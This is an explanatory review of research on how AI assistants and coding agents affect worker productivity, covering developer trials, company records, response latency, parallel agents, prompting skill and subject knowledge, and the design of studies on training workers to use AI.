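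This explanation assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with. The first trial gives some support for that, since developers did better with AI on tasks where they expected larger savings. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a similar pattern in the newer data. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a large difference, so the gap may be exaggerated. TFD also calculated that the overall saving would be about 20%, compared with 6% in the data, if half the tasks and developers were missing and AI would have helped them unusually much. This roughly illustrates how much selection could matter, and TFD deliberately leaned towards high values.

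Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one completed none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the average time without AI would look too short, and the time saved by using AI would look too small. Timing was also less reliable because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

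One solution is to give everyone the same tasks, so nobody can hold one back. Bennett et al. (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, have registered an experiment in which participants at a firm in India work through two blocks of seven programming tasks. The AI models also attempt every task alone, which will show what the participants add. The drawback is that developers no longer work on problems they chose in their own projects, which was the main strength of METR's trials.

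### What developers say they gain

Surveys can include people who refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, which would cut the time spent on the same tasks by two thirds. That is far more than the savings in METR's experiments.

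Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work than in its speed, with median value gains between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR asked. People can save a lot of time on work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but gain little value from it because the project hardly needs it.

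Even the value estimates may be too high. Respondents later estimated their March 2025 gain at 1.3 times, yet the METR trial running at that time measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so both results could be correct, but the trial had already shown how inaccurate such beliefs can be. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

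The sample may also favour enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Still, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This suggests that many people value the tools highly, though perhaps partly because the tools make work easier rather than faster.

### Newer tools and larger samples

Company records don't depend on people's memory, and they cover far more people than METR's experiments. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. Both agents can edit files and run programs on a developer's instructions. Over almost four months, adopters merged 24% more pull requests than a statistical model predicted without the agents (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). They already had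 older versions of Copilot, so this increase was in addition to any gain from those.

The engineers chose whether to use the agents, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues pretended that the rollout had happened three months earlier, they found no effect, which makes a lasting difference between adopters and other engineers a less likely explanation. But an engineer might have started using an agent because a new project required a lot of coding, and would then have merged more pull requests anyway.

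Comparing each engineer's own weeks has a similar weakness, because engineers could both use an agent more and merge more pull requests in weeks when they do more coding. They merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on at least five days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools. They acknowledge that counting merged pull requests leaves out possible drawbacks such as more complicated code.

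The gain lasted throughout the study. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found that an initial boost had disappeared by the third month.

Writing more code creates more for people to check. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. These are the estimated totals for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic code completion to agents that work independently:

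| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Developers produced 17 times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that still depend on people, especially reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. Some of the extra code may also be longer than it needs to be. Counting lines or commits would therefore greatly overstate the productivity gain.

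Records from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking development teams, also suggest that more work is reaching reviewers. *Vibe Coding* reports that, among 22,000 developers, individual output was still higher with AI in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. These are growth rates, so they don't show whether the extra review took more hours than the developers saved. If AI saved a developer five hours of coding a week but doubled review from one hour to two, it would still save time overall.

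### Why the setting matters

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025. On average, AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.58. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in firms and 0.01 in open-source projects. Only the laboratory effect was clearly different from zero, and the differences between settings were larger than chance would easily explain.

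Maier and colleagues point out that laboratory tasks are usually short and clearly defined and require little knowledge of existing code. At work, developers also have to coordinate with colleagues, fit new code into old code and meet quality standards. In Peng's experiment, participants were finished when their code passed the twelve tests. In METR's trial, the code also had to satisfy a reviewer who knew the project and expected proper documentation and a consistent style. A draft that would count as finished in Peng's experiment might need another hour of repair in METR's trial.

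Part of the gap between laboratory and firm effects probably comes from measuring them in standard deviations. Before Copilot arrived, the Microsoft developers in the Cui study completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. A 26% increase is 0.22 pull requests, or 0.15 standard deviations. Output varies less when everyone does the same task in a laboratory, so the same percentage gain is a larger effect. An effect of 0.19 in firms can therefore be a substantial gain in output.

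The evidence is also thin, with only three studies in firms and four in open source. Studies with a lower risk of bias found an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, weaker methods account for some of the apparent gain.

Maier and colleagues' combined estimate changed little as they added newer studies, and they suggest that better models may not be the main reason for productivity gains. But an average over several years changes slowly as new results are added, and it could hide an improvement in the tools if later studies took place in harder settings. METR's returning developers are a closer comparison because the same people kept working on their own projects. The first trial, which included them, found a 19% slowdown. Less than a year later, these developers appeared to be 18% faster with AI, even though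 they held back some of the tasks where they expected it to help most.

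## Waiting for the answer

The time formula counts every minute of waiting (L) as working time. That is right only if the worker does nothing else useful in the meantime. A worker who turns to another job loses just the time it takes to get back into the first one, for instance by rereading the request and remembering what to look for. The effective cost of a wait is therefore

idle time + time needed to return to the task

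Suppose the analyst from the earlier example gives the 60-minute market summary to an agent that runs for 20 minutes, and the draft turns out to be sound:

| Minutes | Analyst sits idle | Analyst does other work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | 4 | 4 |
| Lost to the wait | 20 | 5 |
| Checking | 12 | 12 |
| Analyst's time per summary | 36 | 21 |
| Time until the summary is ready | 36 | 41 |

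An analyst who sits idle while waiting for the AI's answer is 1.7 times as productive as without AI, and one who does other work while waiting is 2.9 times as productive, although the summary is ready five minutes later.

Switching to another task during a wait saves time only if returning to the first task takes less time than the wait. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research by Meyer and colleagues in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. A developer who needs 30 minutes to recover would save time by waiting through a 20-minute run. People may recover faster from a switch they planned, but the same paper cites a study of 17 developers in which interrupting oneself could be more disruptive than being interrupted.

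### The older thresholds

Long before chatbots, interface researchers settled on three rough limits for response time, which the usability expert Jakob Nielsen explains on his website, UX Tigers. If a result appears within about 0.1 seconds, users feel they caused it directly. Within 1 second, they notice the delay but keep their train of thought. After about 10 seconds, their attention drifts.

These limits describe attention, but IBM also measured how response time affected work. Doherty and Thadhani (1982) reported that programmers completed about 180 commands an hour when the computer took 3 seconds to respond, and 371 when it took 0.3 seconds. Each command took 10.3 seconds less, 2.7 because the computer responded faster and 7.6 because the programmers entered the next command sooner. Doherty argued that people keep a short sequence of actions in mind, and a delay makes them think it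 through again. In tests at one IBM laboratory, engineers took 82 minutes to lay out the wiring of a circuit card when the response time was 0.6 seconds, and 66 minutes when it was 0.25 seconds.

IBM sold faster computers, so it had an interest in these results. The results also come from people who entered a command every few seconds. Someone who sends an AI six requests in half an hour has far fewer chances to lose their train of thought.

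### Code completion

Code completion is the AI tool most like those old terminals. It suggests code while the developer types, and the next keystroke makes a pending suggestion useless. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that developers at Meta were content with delays of 300 to 500 milliseconds but not with delays of more than a second, and that they accepted fewer suggestions when the delay was longer.

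*Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta then made the tool faster. The median wait fell from 440 to 280 milliseconds for single-line suggestions and from 2,000 to 750 for longer ones, and developers accepted 16% more characters of suggested code. Meta tested the changes in randomised experiments among tens of thousands of engineers. One change cut the median generation time by 29%, and as a result developers saw 26% more suggestions and accepted 17% more, although the acceptance rate fell slightly. Speed helped mainly because more suggestions arrived before the developer resumed typing. Accepted characters don't measure finished software, so the gain in output could be much smaller than 16%.

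Suggestions can also appear too early. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports that developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions that appeared without a deliberate delay, 15.4% after a fixed delay, and 18.6% when the delay adapted to the developer's behaviour. A short delay keeps the tool from interrupting someone who is still typing. But the three versions ran one after another, not in a randomised comparison, and a higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that developers accepted more code in total. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), accepted suggestions took longer to arrive than rejected ones, perhaps because developers who have paused are more ready to read them.

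The break-even rule for suggestions in customer support applies here too, with the wait added to the checking time. According to *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is at least

(checking time + wait) / (writing time if rejected − editing time if accepted)

Suppose checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds, waiting for it takes 1 second, editing it takes 4 seconds, and writing the code by hand takes 20 seconds. To avoid losing time on average, the programmer must have at least a 4/16, or 25%, chance of using the suggestion. If the wait is 3 seconds, the chance has to be at least 37.5%.

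### Chat

In a chat, the user has already stopped to ask a question, so a few seconds' wait matters less. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* with 240 adults in the United States. They randomly assigned each person to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer, after which the text appeared at the same speed for everyone. Each person did three tasks with GPT-4o. About half did creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wants to become an artist.

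The delay had no clear effect on how many requests people sent or how often they copied and pasted text. The type of task did affect the number of requests, which averaged 6.2 for the three creation tasks and 5.1 for the three advice tasks.

However, the delay changed what people thought of the answers. On a scale of 1 to 7, people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 2-second group also found the answers less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44), while the 20-second group didn't differ clearly from either. Delay had no clear effect on ratings of clarity, trust or workload. The same model wrote all the answers, so waiting itself seems to have made them look better. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Longer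 waits could add to over-trust if people also check slow answers less carefully, which the experiment didn't test.

Tan and colleagues measured behaviour and perception, not output per hour. Each person made five or six requests, so waiting 20 seconds instead of 2 added less than two minutes to a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. Even a good measure of output might therefore have shown little effect. Participants had no real deadline, and only five mentioned using the wait productively, for example to plan the next request. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose actual delays were well above the assigned ones, which may have made the groups slightly less comparable.

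People are less patient in spoken conversation. Another result about perception, from *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), is that talking to AI characters in virtual reality became noticeably less pleasant when replies took more than 4 seconds.

### Waiting for agents

Agents take far longer than the 10-second limit. Nielsen compares runs that take hours to the batch processing of the 1960s, when people submitted a job to a computer and collected the result later. But many runs are much shorter. When working on production software, developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents small tasks that took from a few dozen seconds to a minute. Some runs lasted 15 to 25 minutes, mostly for prototypes or among very experienced users.

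Waits of a minute or so are awkward because they are too short for other serious work. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use agents daily. Eleven said they switched to another work task while waiting, and seven mentioned their phone or social media. One said a run might take five seconds or an hour, which makes it hard to plan what to do meanwhile. Those who switched tasks also had to keep checking whether the agent had finished or needed an answer, so they never gave the other task their full attention.

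Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent for mistakes. One noticed it looking in the wrong folder and stopped the run. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched an agent's output and intervened when necessary. Watching saves time if it catches an error that would take longer to repair at the end. But Pu's interviewees mostly found the agent's running notes hard to follow and often felt watching was a waste of time.

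Pu and colleagues then built a side chat, a second AI assistant that can see what the agent is doing, answer questions about it and suggest next steps. Sixteen people made short videos or simple web programs, once with the side chat and once without. The median wait was about 75 seconds. People spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs when they had the side chat, compared with 35% when they didn't. With the side chat, they felt less distracted and thought they had made more progress, but they found the work more mentally demanding (5 instead of 2.5 on a 7-point scale). The study didn't measure whether they produced more.

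Evidence from everyday work is harder to interpret. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used two years of logs from 800 developers. Switches to the coding program rose by an average of 6.4 per month among AI users and fell by 7.6 among non-users. In a survey, about as many developers said AI had reduced their switching between tasks as said it had increased it. The logs record window changes, not lost time, and a developer who switches often may be making good use of waits. In the 2025 METR trial, Becker and colleagues analysed screen recordings and found that developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time when they could use AI.

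### Running several agents at once

Many developers fill the wait by starting another agent. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft Research who regularly run agents in parallel, and eight typically ran three at once. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) runs between three and eight agents, and saves jobs of one to two hours for times when something else needs the developer's attention.

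The worker's own time limits how many agents are useful. In the example above, each summary takes 21 minutes of the analyst's time and 20 minutes of the agent's. Two agents are therefore enough to keep the analyst busy, and a third would only add drafts waiting to be checked. More agents would help only if each draft needed less of the analyst's time.

All 14 of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. They forgot what they had asked an agent to do, or discovered that one had been waiting for an answer. One developer found that when agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

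Long and colleagues built a program that plans which tasks can run in parallel and shows which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks, once with the program and once without it. With it, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran about three agents instead of two at the busiest moment. This shows that better supervision tools can help, but it doesn't show that several agents are better than one, because developers could run several in both conditions. They also didn't have to review or merge the code, which would be much of the extra work.

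METR looked for the effect of parallel work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. METR compared this with the time staff spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. By this measure, tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. The person with the largest saving ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

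One person's results can't show that parallel agents caused the saving, and METR regards even the saving itself as an upper bound on the gain in productivity:

- Staff used the agent where they expected it to help. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall.
- Some of the work was worth little. One person judged that 3.5 of 8 pieces of work, about 47% of the estimated time, wouldn't have been done without AI.
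- The language model usually estimated longer times than people did, in a comparison of only 34 estimates.

The method also leaves out any ten-minute period in which someone read output or waited without typing. But METR's trials randomised tasks one at a time, so they may have missed some of what developers gain by running several agents.

### Slower but more accurate

A more accurate model often takes longer to answer. The wait is worthwhile if it takes less of the worker's time than the better answer saves in checking, repair and dealing with missed errors. In the GDPval calculation, for example, GPT-4o's speed didn't make up for its poor drafts.

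There is very little direct evidence on this trade-off. The closest comes from Meta's move from single-line to longer code suggestions, which took more time to generate. At first, developers saw fewer suggestions because they kept typing before the longer ones appeared. Dunay and colleagues report that once Meta had shortened the wait, the longer suggestions made up only 16% of those shown but 42% of the characters accepted. However, this trade-off was between speed and length rather than speed and accuracy. None of these studies gave people faster and slower AI models and measured how much finished, checked work they produced per hour.

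The time formula can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose a fast model takes 1 minute and 40% of its drafts are faulty, while a slow one takes 10 minutes and 10% are faulty. The worker catches 90% of faulty drafts and repairs each in 20 minutes. The slow model saves an average of 5.4 minutes of repair per task:

- A worker who sits idle loses 9 more minutes to waiting, so the slow model adds 3.6 minutes per task.
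- A worker who does other work during the slow run and needs 5 minutes to return loses only 4 more minutes, so the slow model saves 1.4.
- If a faulty draft takes 60 minutes to redo, the slow model saves 16.2 minutes of repair and is the better choice for both workers.

The slow model also reduces the share of tasks with an escaped error from 4% to 1%. If each escaped error later wastes two hours, this saves another 3.6 minutes per task on average, exactly enough for the idle worker to break even.

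The same reasoning applies to paying for speed. The faster version of Fable 5.2, which costs twice as much, would shorten a 45-minute run to 18 minutes. This would save 27 minutes of working time for someone with nothing else to do, but hardly any for someone with other work, though they would still get the result sooner.

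## Prompting skill and subject knowledge

A worker can get fewer faulty drafts by using a slower, more accurate model or by writing a better request (prompt), though the latter takes the worker's own time. In the market-summary example, the analyst catches 90% of faulty drafts and rewrites each one in 60 minutes. An extra minute spent on the request saves a minute of rewriting if it lowers the error rate by about 1.9 percentage points (1/54). If the analyst can repair a fault in 20 minutes, the error rate has to fall by about 5.6 points (1/18) to save the same minute.

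### What a skilled user does

Suppose a manager wants a summary of customer complaints. A weak request would be:

> Summarise last quarter's complaints.

An improved request for the same task would be:

> Write a one-page summary of the attached 212 complaints from July to September. It is for our head of operations, who has to decide on Friday whether to change delivery companies. Count the complaints by cause and compare the counts with the attached report for April to June. Leave out customers' names. Give the complaint number for every example, and list any complaints you can't classify.

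The weak request leaves the AI to guess who will read the summary and why. OpenAI's *Prompting fundamentals* (2026) recommends stating the task, giving the context and describing the ideal output, and the improved request does all three. It also tells the AI to leave out names, and it makes the draft easier to check, because the manager can look up the numbered examples and see whether the counts add up to 212. A manager who knows the business will also check for likely mistakes, such as a late refund counted as a late delivery.

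Skilled users split larger jobs into steps, for instance by approving a list of causes before asking for the summary. After a poor answer, they explain what is wrong with it, since "count refunds separately" is more informative than "try again". However, OpenAI warns that too much extra information can make an answer less helpful.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) measured how often people refined and questioned the work of its assistant, Claude, in 9,830 conversations during one week in January. Users refined the work by building on earlier answers in 85.7% of the conversations, though the sample included only conversations with several exchanges. Users who did this were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. This doesn't prove that refining the work makes people more critical, because they may do more of both on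 difficult tasks.

When Claude produced something like a document or a program, users gave more direction but showed fewer signs of checking it. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to give examples, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Some may have checked outside the conversation, for example by running the code.

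### How much of a better model's gain comes from the user

When a model improves, people may also change how they use it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each change contributes to better results. In two online experiments, 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. Each used one of three image generators, chosen at random: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt without the user's knowledge.

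In the first experiment (December 2023), 1,893 people tried to copy a target picture as closely as possible. In the second (summer 2025), 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief. One brief, for a family brewery in Vermont, asked for a pine tree, hops and barley. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. They earned $4, and the top fifth received an $8 bonus. Software measured how closely each copy resembled its target, and a language model judged the logos in nearly 21 million pairwise comparisons.

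Jahani and colleagues describe the quality of the result with a simple formula:

quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity to turn a prompt into the right output, s is the user's prompting skill, and x is the effort the user puts into writing and refining prompts. Quality rises towards a maximum of 1, and each further unit of effort adds less. If a unit of effort costs the user k, measured on the same scale as quality, the user does best to stop at

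x = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

which gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs). Suppose a user has a skill of 0.5, effort costs 0.15 per unit, and a new model doubles θ from 0.4 to 0.8:

| | Effort | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old effort | 1.44 | 0.25 |
| New model, old effort | 1.44 | 0.44 |
| New model, new effort | 2.45 | 0.63 |

The better model raises quality by 0.19 on its own. It also makes effort more worthwhile, so the user puts in more, which adds another 0.19.

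The formula gives the opposite result when effort is less burdensome. If k is 0.05, the upgrade lowers the user's best effort from 6.9 to 5.2. Quality still rises from 0.75 to 0.88, but it would have reached 0.94 with unchanged effort, so the user takes part of the improvement as saved time. A better model increases effort only while θs is below about 2.7 times k. Jahani and colleagues assume that effort is little burden, so their formula doesn't explain why people wrote prompts about 24% longer with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2.

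Jahani and colleagues estimated the middle row of the table from real data by rerunning prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. Any improvement must come from the model, because the prompts are the same. The researchers then compared these results with those of people who had written their prompts for DALL-E 3. The difference between these two groups comes from the users, because both sets of prompts ran on the same model and people were randomly assigned to the model they wrote for.

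| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from DALL-E 3 (standard deviations) | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share due to the model | 51% | 93% |
| Share due to changed prompts | 48% | 7% |
| Change in the gain with automatic rewriting | −58% | +3% |

The contrast between half and 7% comes more from the models than from the users, because DALL-E 3 was much better at logos regardless of what people typed. Multiplying the shares by the total gains shows that changed prompts added about 0.09 standard deviations when people copied a picture and 0.04 when they designed a logo, while the model alone added about 0.10 and 0.53.

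The shares are also imprecise. Judging by the reported p-values, the users' share could be from about 6% to 90% for pictures and from 0% to about 16% for logos. In both experiments, the upgrade improved the weakest results most, mainly because of the model itself. On DALL-E 2, prompts written for DALL-E 3 did not clearly outperform prompts written for DALL-E 2, which suggests that added detail helps only if the model can use it.

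GPT-4 usually rewrote prompts by adding detail or rephrasing them. This hindered people trying to match a particular picture, because the additions often didn't fit it. Software that rewrites prompts without showing the user can therefore undo careful wording, at least when the user wants something specific. For logos, the 3% improvement could easily be due to chance.

### From pictures to office work

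Jahani and colleagues argue that tasks with a fixed goal, such as classifying documents or writing text to a company's brand rules, make up most routine office work. If they are right, the picture experiment is the better guide to such work. The experiment also resembles office work in that the participant could see the target but the model had no access to it, just as a manager has information about a client that an assistant lacks.

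Copying a picture differs from office work in other ways. Participants could immediately see whether an image matched and learn from every attempt, but a wrong revenue figure can't be spotted just by looking at it. The image generators also treated each prompt separately. In a chat, the assistant has the earlier messages, so a user can fix a poor first request with a short remark, and the first wording matters less. The experiments covered only one upgrade and sessions of under half an hour. For all these reasons, the figure of one half is unlikely to apply to reports or spreadsheets.

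OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI models on real office tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long set of general instructions, mostly about formatting and checking its own files. It had to convert each document into images, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and compare the result with the request. GPT-5 then inspected its files in 97% of cases, up from 15%. It no longer produced the black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs, and the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

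After Patwardhan and colleagues changed GPT-5's instructions and the surrounding software, experts preferred its work to the professional's 5 percentage points more often. In GDPval's time calculation, this would save an expert about 20 minutes per task on average, because the expert would have to redo 5 fewer tasks in every 100, at 404 minutes each. The instructions may not account for the whole gain, since the software changes included having GPT-5 pick the best of four drafts.

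These instructions didn't depend on the task, so one person could write them once for a whole company. Context is harder to supply in advance. In the separate test of shorter requests, Patwardhan and colleagues removed details such as where to find particular data in the files and how to approach the problem, and GPT-5 did worse.

### Skill with AI or knowledge of the subject

The improved complaints request depends on both skill with AI and knowledge of the business, and studies disagree about which matters more. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found that skill with AI mattered more. Anand and Idan asked 179 students, mostly engineers at Texas A&M University, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a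 language model.

Students who had studied with ChatGPT averaged 56% on the exam afterwards, compared with 48% for the others. Students with better grades or more prior knowledge didn't gain clearly more from ChatGPT, but those with more "AI interaction competence" did. Anand and Idan use this term for skill at asking precise questions, filtering and verifying the answers, and refining the request. Beginners gained more than advanced students, but only if they had this skill.

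The measure of skill is a weak point. Anand and Idan list it among students' self-assessments from before the experiment, but later describe it as inferred from behaviour. A self-assessment partly measures confidence. Students who felt at ease with AI may also have been more interested in the exam topic, which was AI.

The exam also measured what students had learned, not how much work they could produce with AI. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 from the group with it, so those who remained may not be comparable. The study found no clear link with grades, but a sample of 179 students is too small to rule out a moderate one.

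Some of the beginners using ChatGPT also received a roadmap listing the essential topics in a recommended order. They scored 45%, compared with 38% for beginners without one, and their scores varied less (a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22). The difference in averages could be chance (p between 0.05 and 0.10). The roadmap appeared to help students with little AI skill most, but that could also be chance. Another group of beginners had to study for an extra hour each day and did no better, at 37%. The roadmap supplied some of the subject knowledge that beginners need to know what to ask about.

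An experiment at IG Group, a British online trading company, points more directly to subject knowledge. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI lets people do the work of specialists in another occupation. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts who regularly wrote articles for IG's website, 26 marketing specialists who didn't, and 40 technologists, such as software developers and data scientists. Everyone outlined an article and then wrote it, and chance decided who could use IG's own AI tool. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5:

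| | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, all three groups produced outlines of similar quality. The marketing specialists' articles were also about as good as the web analysts', but the technologists' articles weren't, and scored about 3.4 with or without AI.

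*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that the technologists were highly capable with AI tools but often made the drafts worse. They cut what they saw as marketing spin, removed the lines inviting readers to act, and shortened articles below the best length for search engines. One data scientist, who had never written such an article, admitted adding "random stuff" to make it sound more like marketing. Many other technologists simply pasted in the AI's text, according to Harvard Business Review. A score for the AI's unedited draft would show whether the technologists' changes lowered its quality or it was mediocre to begin with.

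The "wall" in the title is a limit on who can replace a specialist, and technologists may still have gained from AI. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports that AI cut average writing time from 87 minutes to 22 and outlining time from 63 to 23. If the technologists saved as much as the average participant, they wrote articles of the same quality about four times as fast. That would be a large productivity gain, but it's useful to IG only if an article that scores 3.4 is good enough to publish. The marketing specialists' close match could also be partly luck, because the experiment had only 12 web analysts, divided between working with and without AI.

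Candelon and Bojinov conclude that companies should prioritise subject knowledge over AI skill, while Anand and Idan's results suggest the reverse. Differences between the tasks explain some of the disagreement. The students were learning a technical subject from an AI that could explain it, and their exam had right answers. The technologists had to judge what would appeal to readers of an investment website, with no answer key. The two kinds of skill also overlap, because Anand and Idan count verifying answers as part of competence with AI, and that usually requires some subject knowledge.

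In the time formula, a good request mainly lowers the error rate. Subject knowledge helps a worker catch a larger share of faults and repair them faster. It can also lower the error rate, because the worker knows which context to include in the request.

People with experience in an occupation don't necessarily write good prompts. *Prompt Coach* (2026) found that the quality of software developers' prompts was almost unrelated to their years of experience (a correlation of 0.11). But the study had only 15 participants, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. Also, an AI graded the prompts rather than the code they produced.

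### Does wording still matter?

Some well-known prompting tricks, such as telling the model to reason step by step before answering, have become less useful because newer models do the same thing unprompted. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction on 36 models in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. The most accurate model gained only 2.7 points compared with when it was asked to answer directly, but 16 points compared with when it was forced to. The first gain was smaller because many models write out their reasoning even when asked not to. Reasoning still improves the answers, but users no longer have to ask for it.

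*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three families on 218 programming tasks. Structured prompts, such as those with worked examples or instructions to reason, helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5, and some made GPT-4o's code worse. The newer Qwen model still benefited substantially, and results for the Mistral models were mixed. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence that the effect depends on the model than evidence of how today's assistants behave.

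OpenAI's advice has moved in the same direction. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired result, and warns that detailed step-by-step instructions written for earlier models can add noise or make answers mechanical. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* describes similar advice for everyday users. They can give a goal, context, an output format and boundaries, but all four are optional, and one or two firm limits, such as keeping approved budget figures unchanged, usually work better than a script.

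Even the advice to split up a task has become less clear. OpenAI's *Prompting* (2025, updated September 2026) says GPT-5 can handle related instructions in one long request, but it still recommends breaking big tasks into smaller steps. This is a developer's advice about its own products, and none of these guides reports an experiment comparing the old and new styles.

A better model can also be more sensitive to wording. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested three models on calculating how electricity flows through a network. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the three, gained most from the right prompt format and lost most from the wrong one. GPT-3.5 Turbo was off by more than 20% in at least nine cases out of ten, whatever the format. Similarly, in the picture experiment, detailed prompts helped only with the better model. Wording may matter most for tasks that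 a model can do but not yet reliably, and less once it does them well.

Better models reduce the need for users to supply context only if the models can find it themselves. A model given only a file of complaints can't tell that the head of operations has to choose a delivery company on Friday. A model with access to the company's email might find that out, but the manager would still need to notice if the model counted late refunds as late deliveries.

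## Training workers to use AI

Companies that give their staff an AI assistant often give them some training too, and the staff's results may then change with practice. Studies often don't separate the effects of access, training and practice. The usual randomised experiment, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe it, measures the effect of access. If the people with AI also take a course, the experiment measures the combined effect of access and the course.

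Suppose people score 50 points on a task without AI, 60 with it, and 64 with it after a course. An experiment that includes only the first and last groups finds a gain of 14 points, although the course added only 4. To isolate the effect of instruction, everyone needs the tool, and chance has to decide who takes the course:

| Groups compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No AI, or AI | Access |
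| No AI, or AI with a course | Access and the course together |
| AI, or AI with a course | The course |
| AI with one course, or AI with another | Which course is better |
| All four combinations of AI and a course | The effect of each, and whether they reinforce each other |

The effect of practice is harder to isolate. Researchers have to follow people for weeks or months, during which the tools also change.

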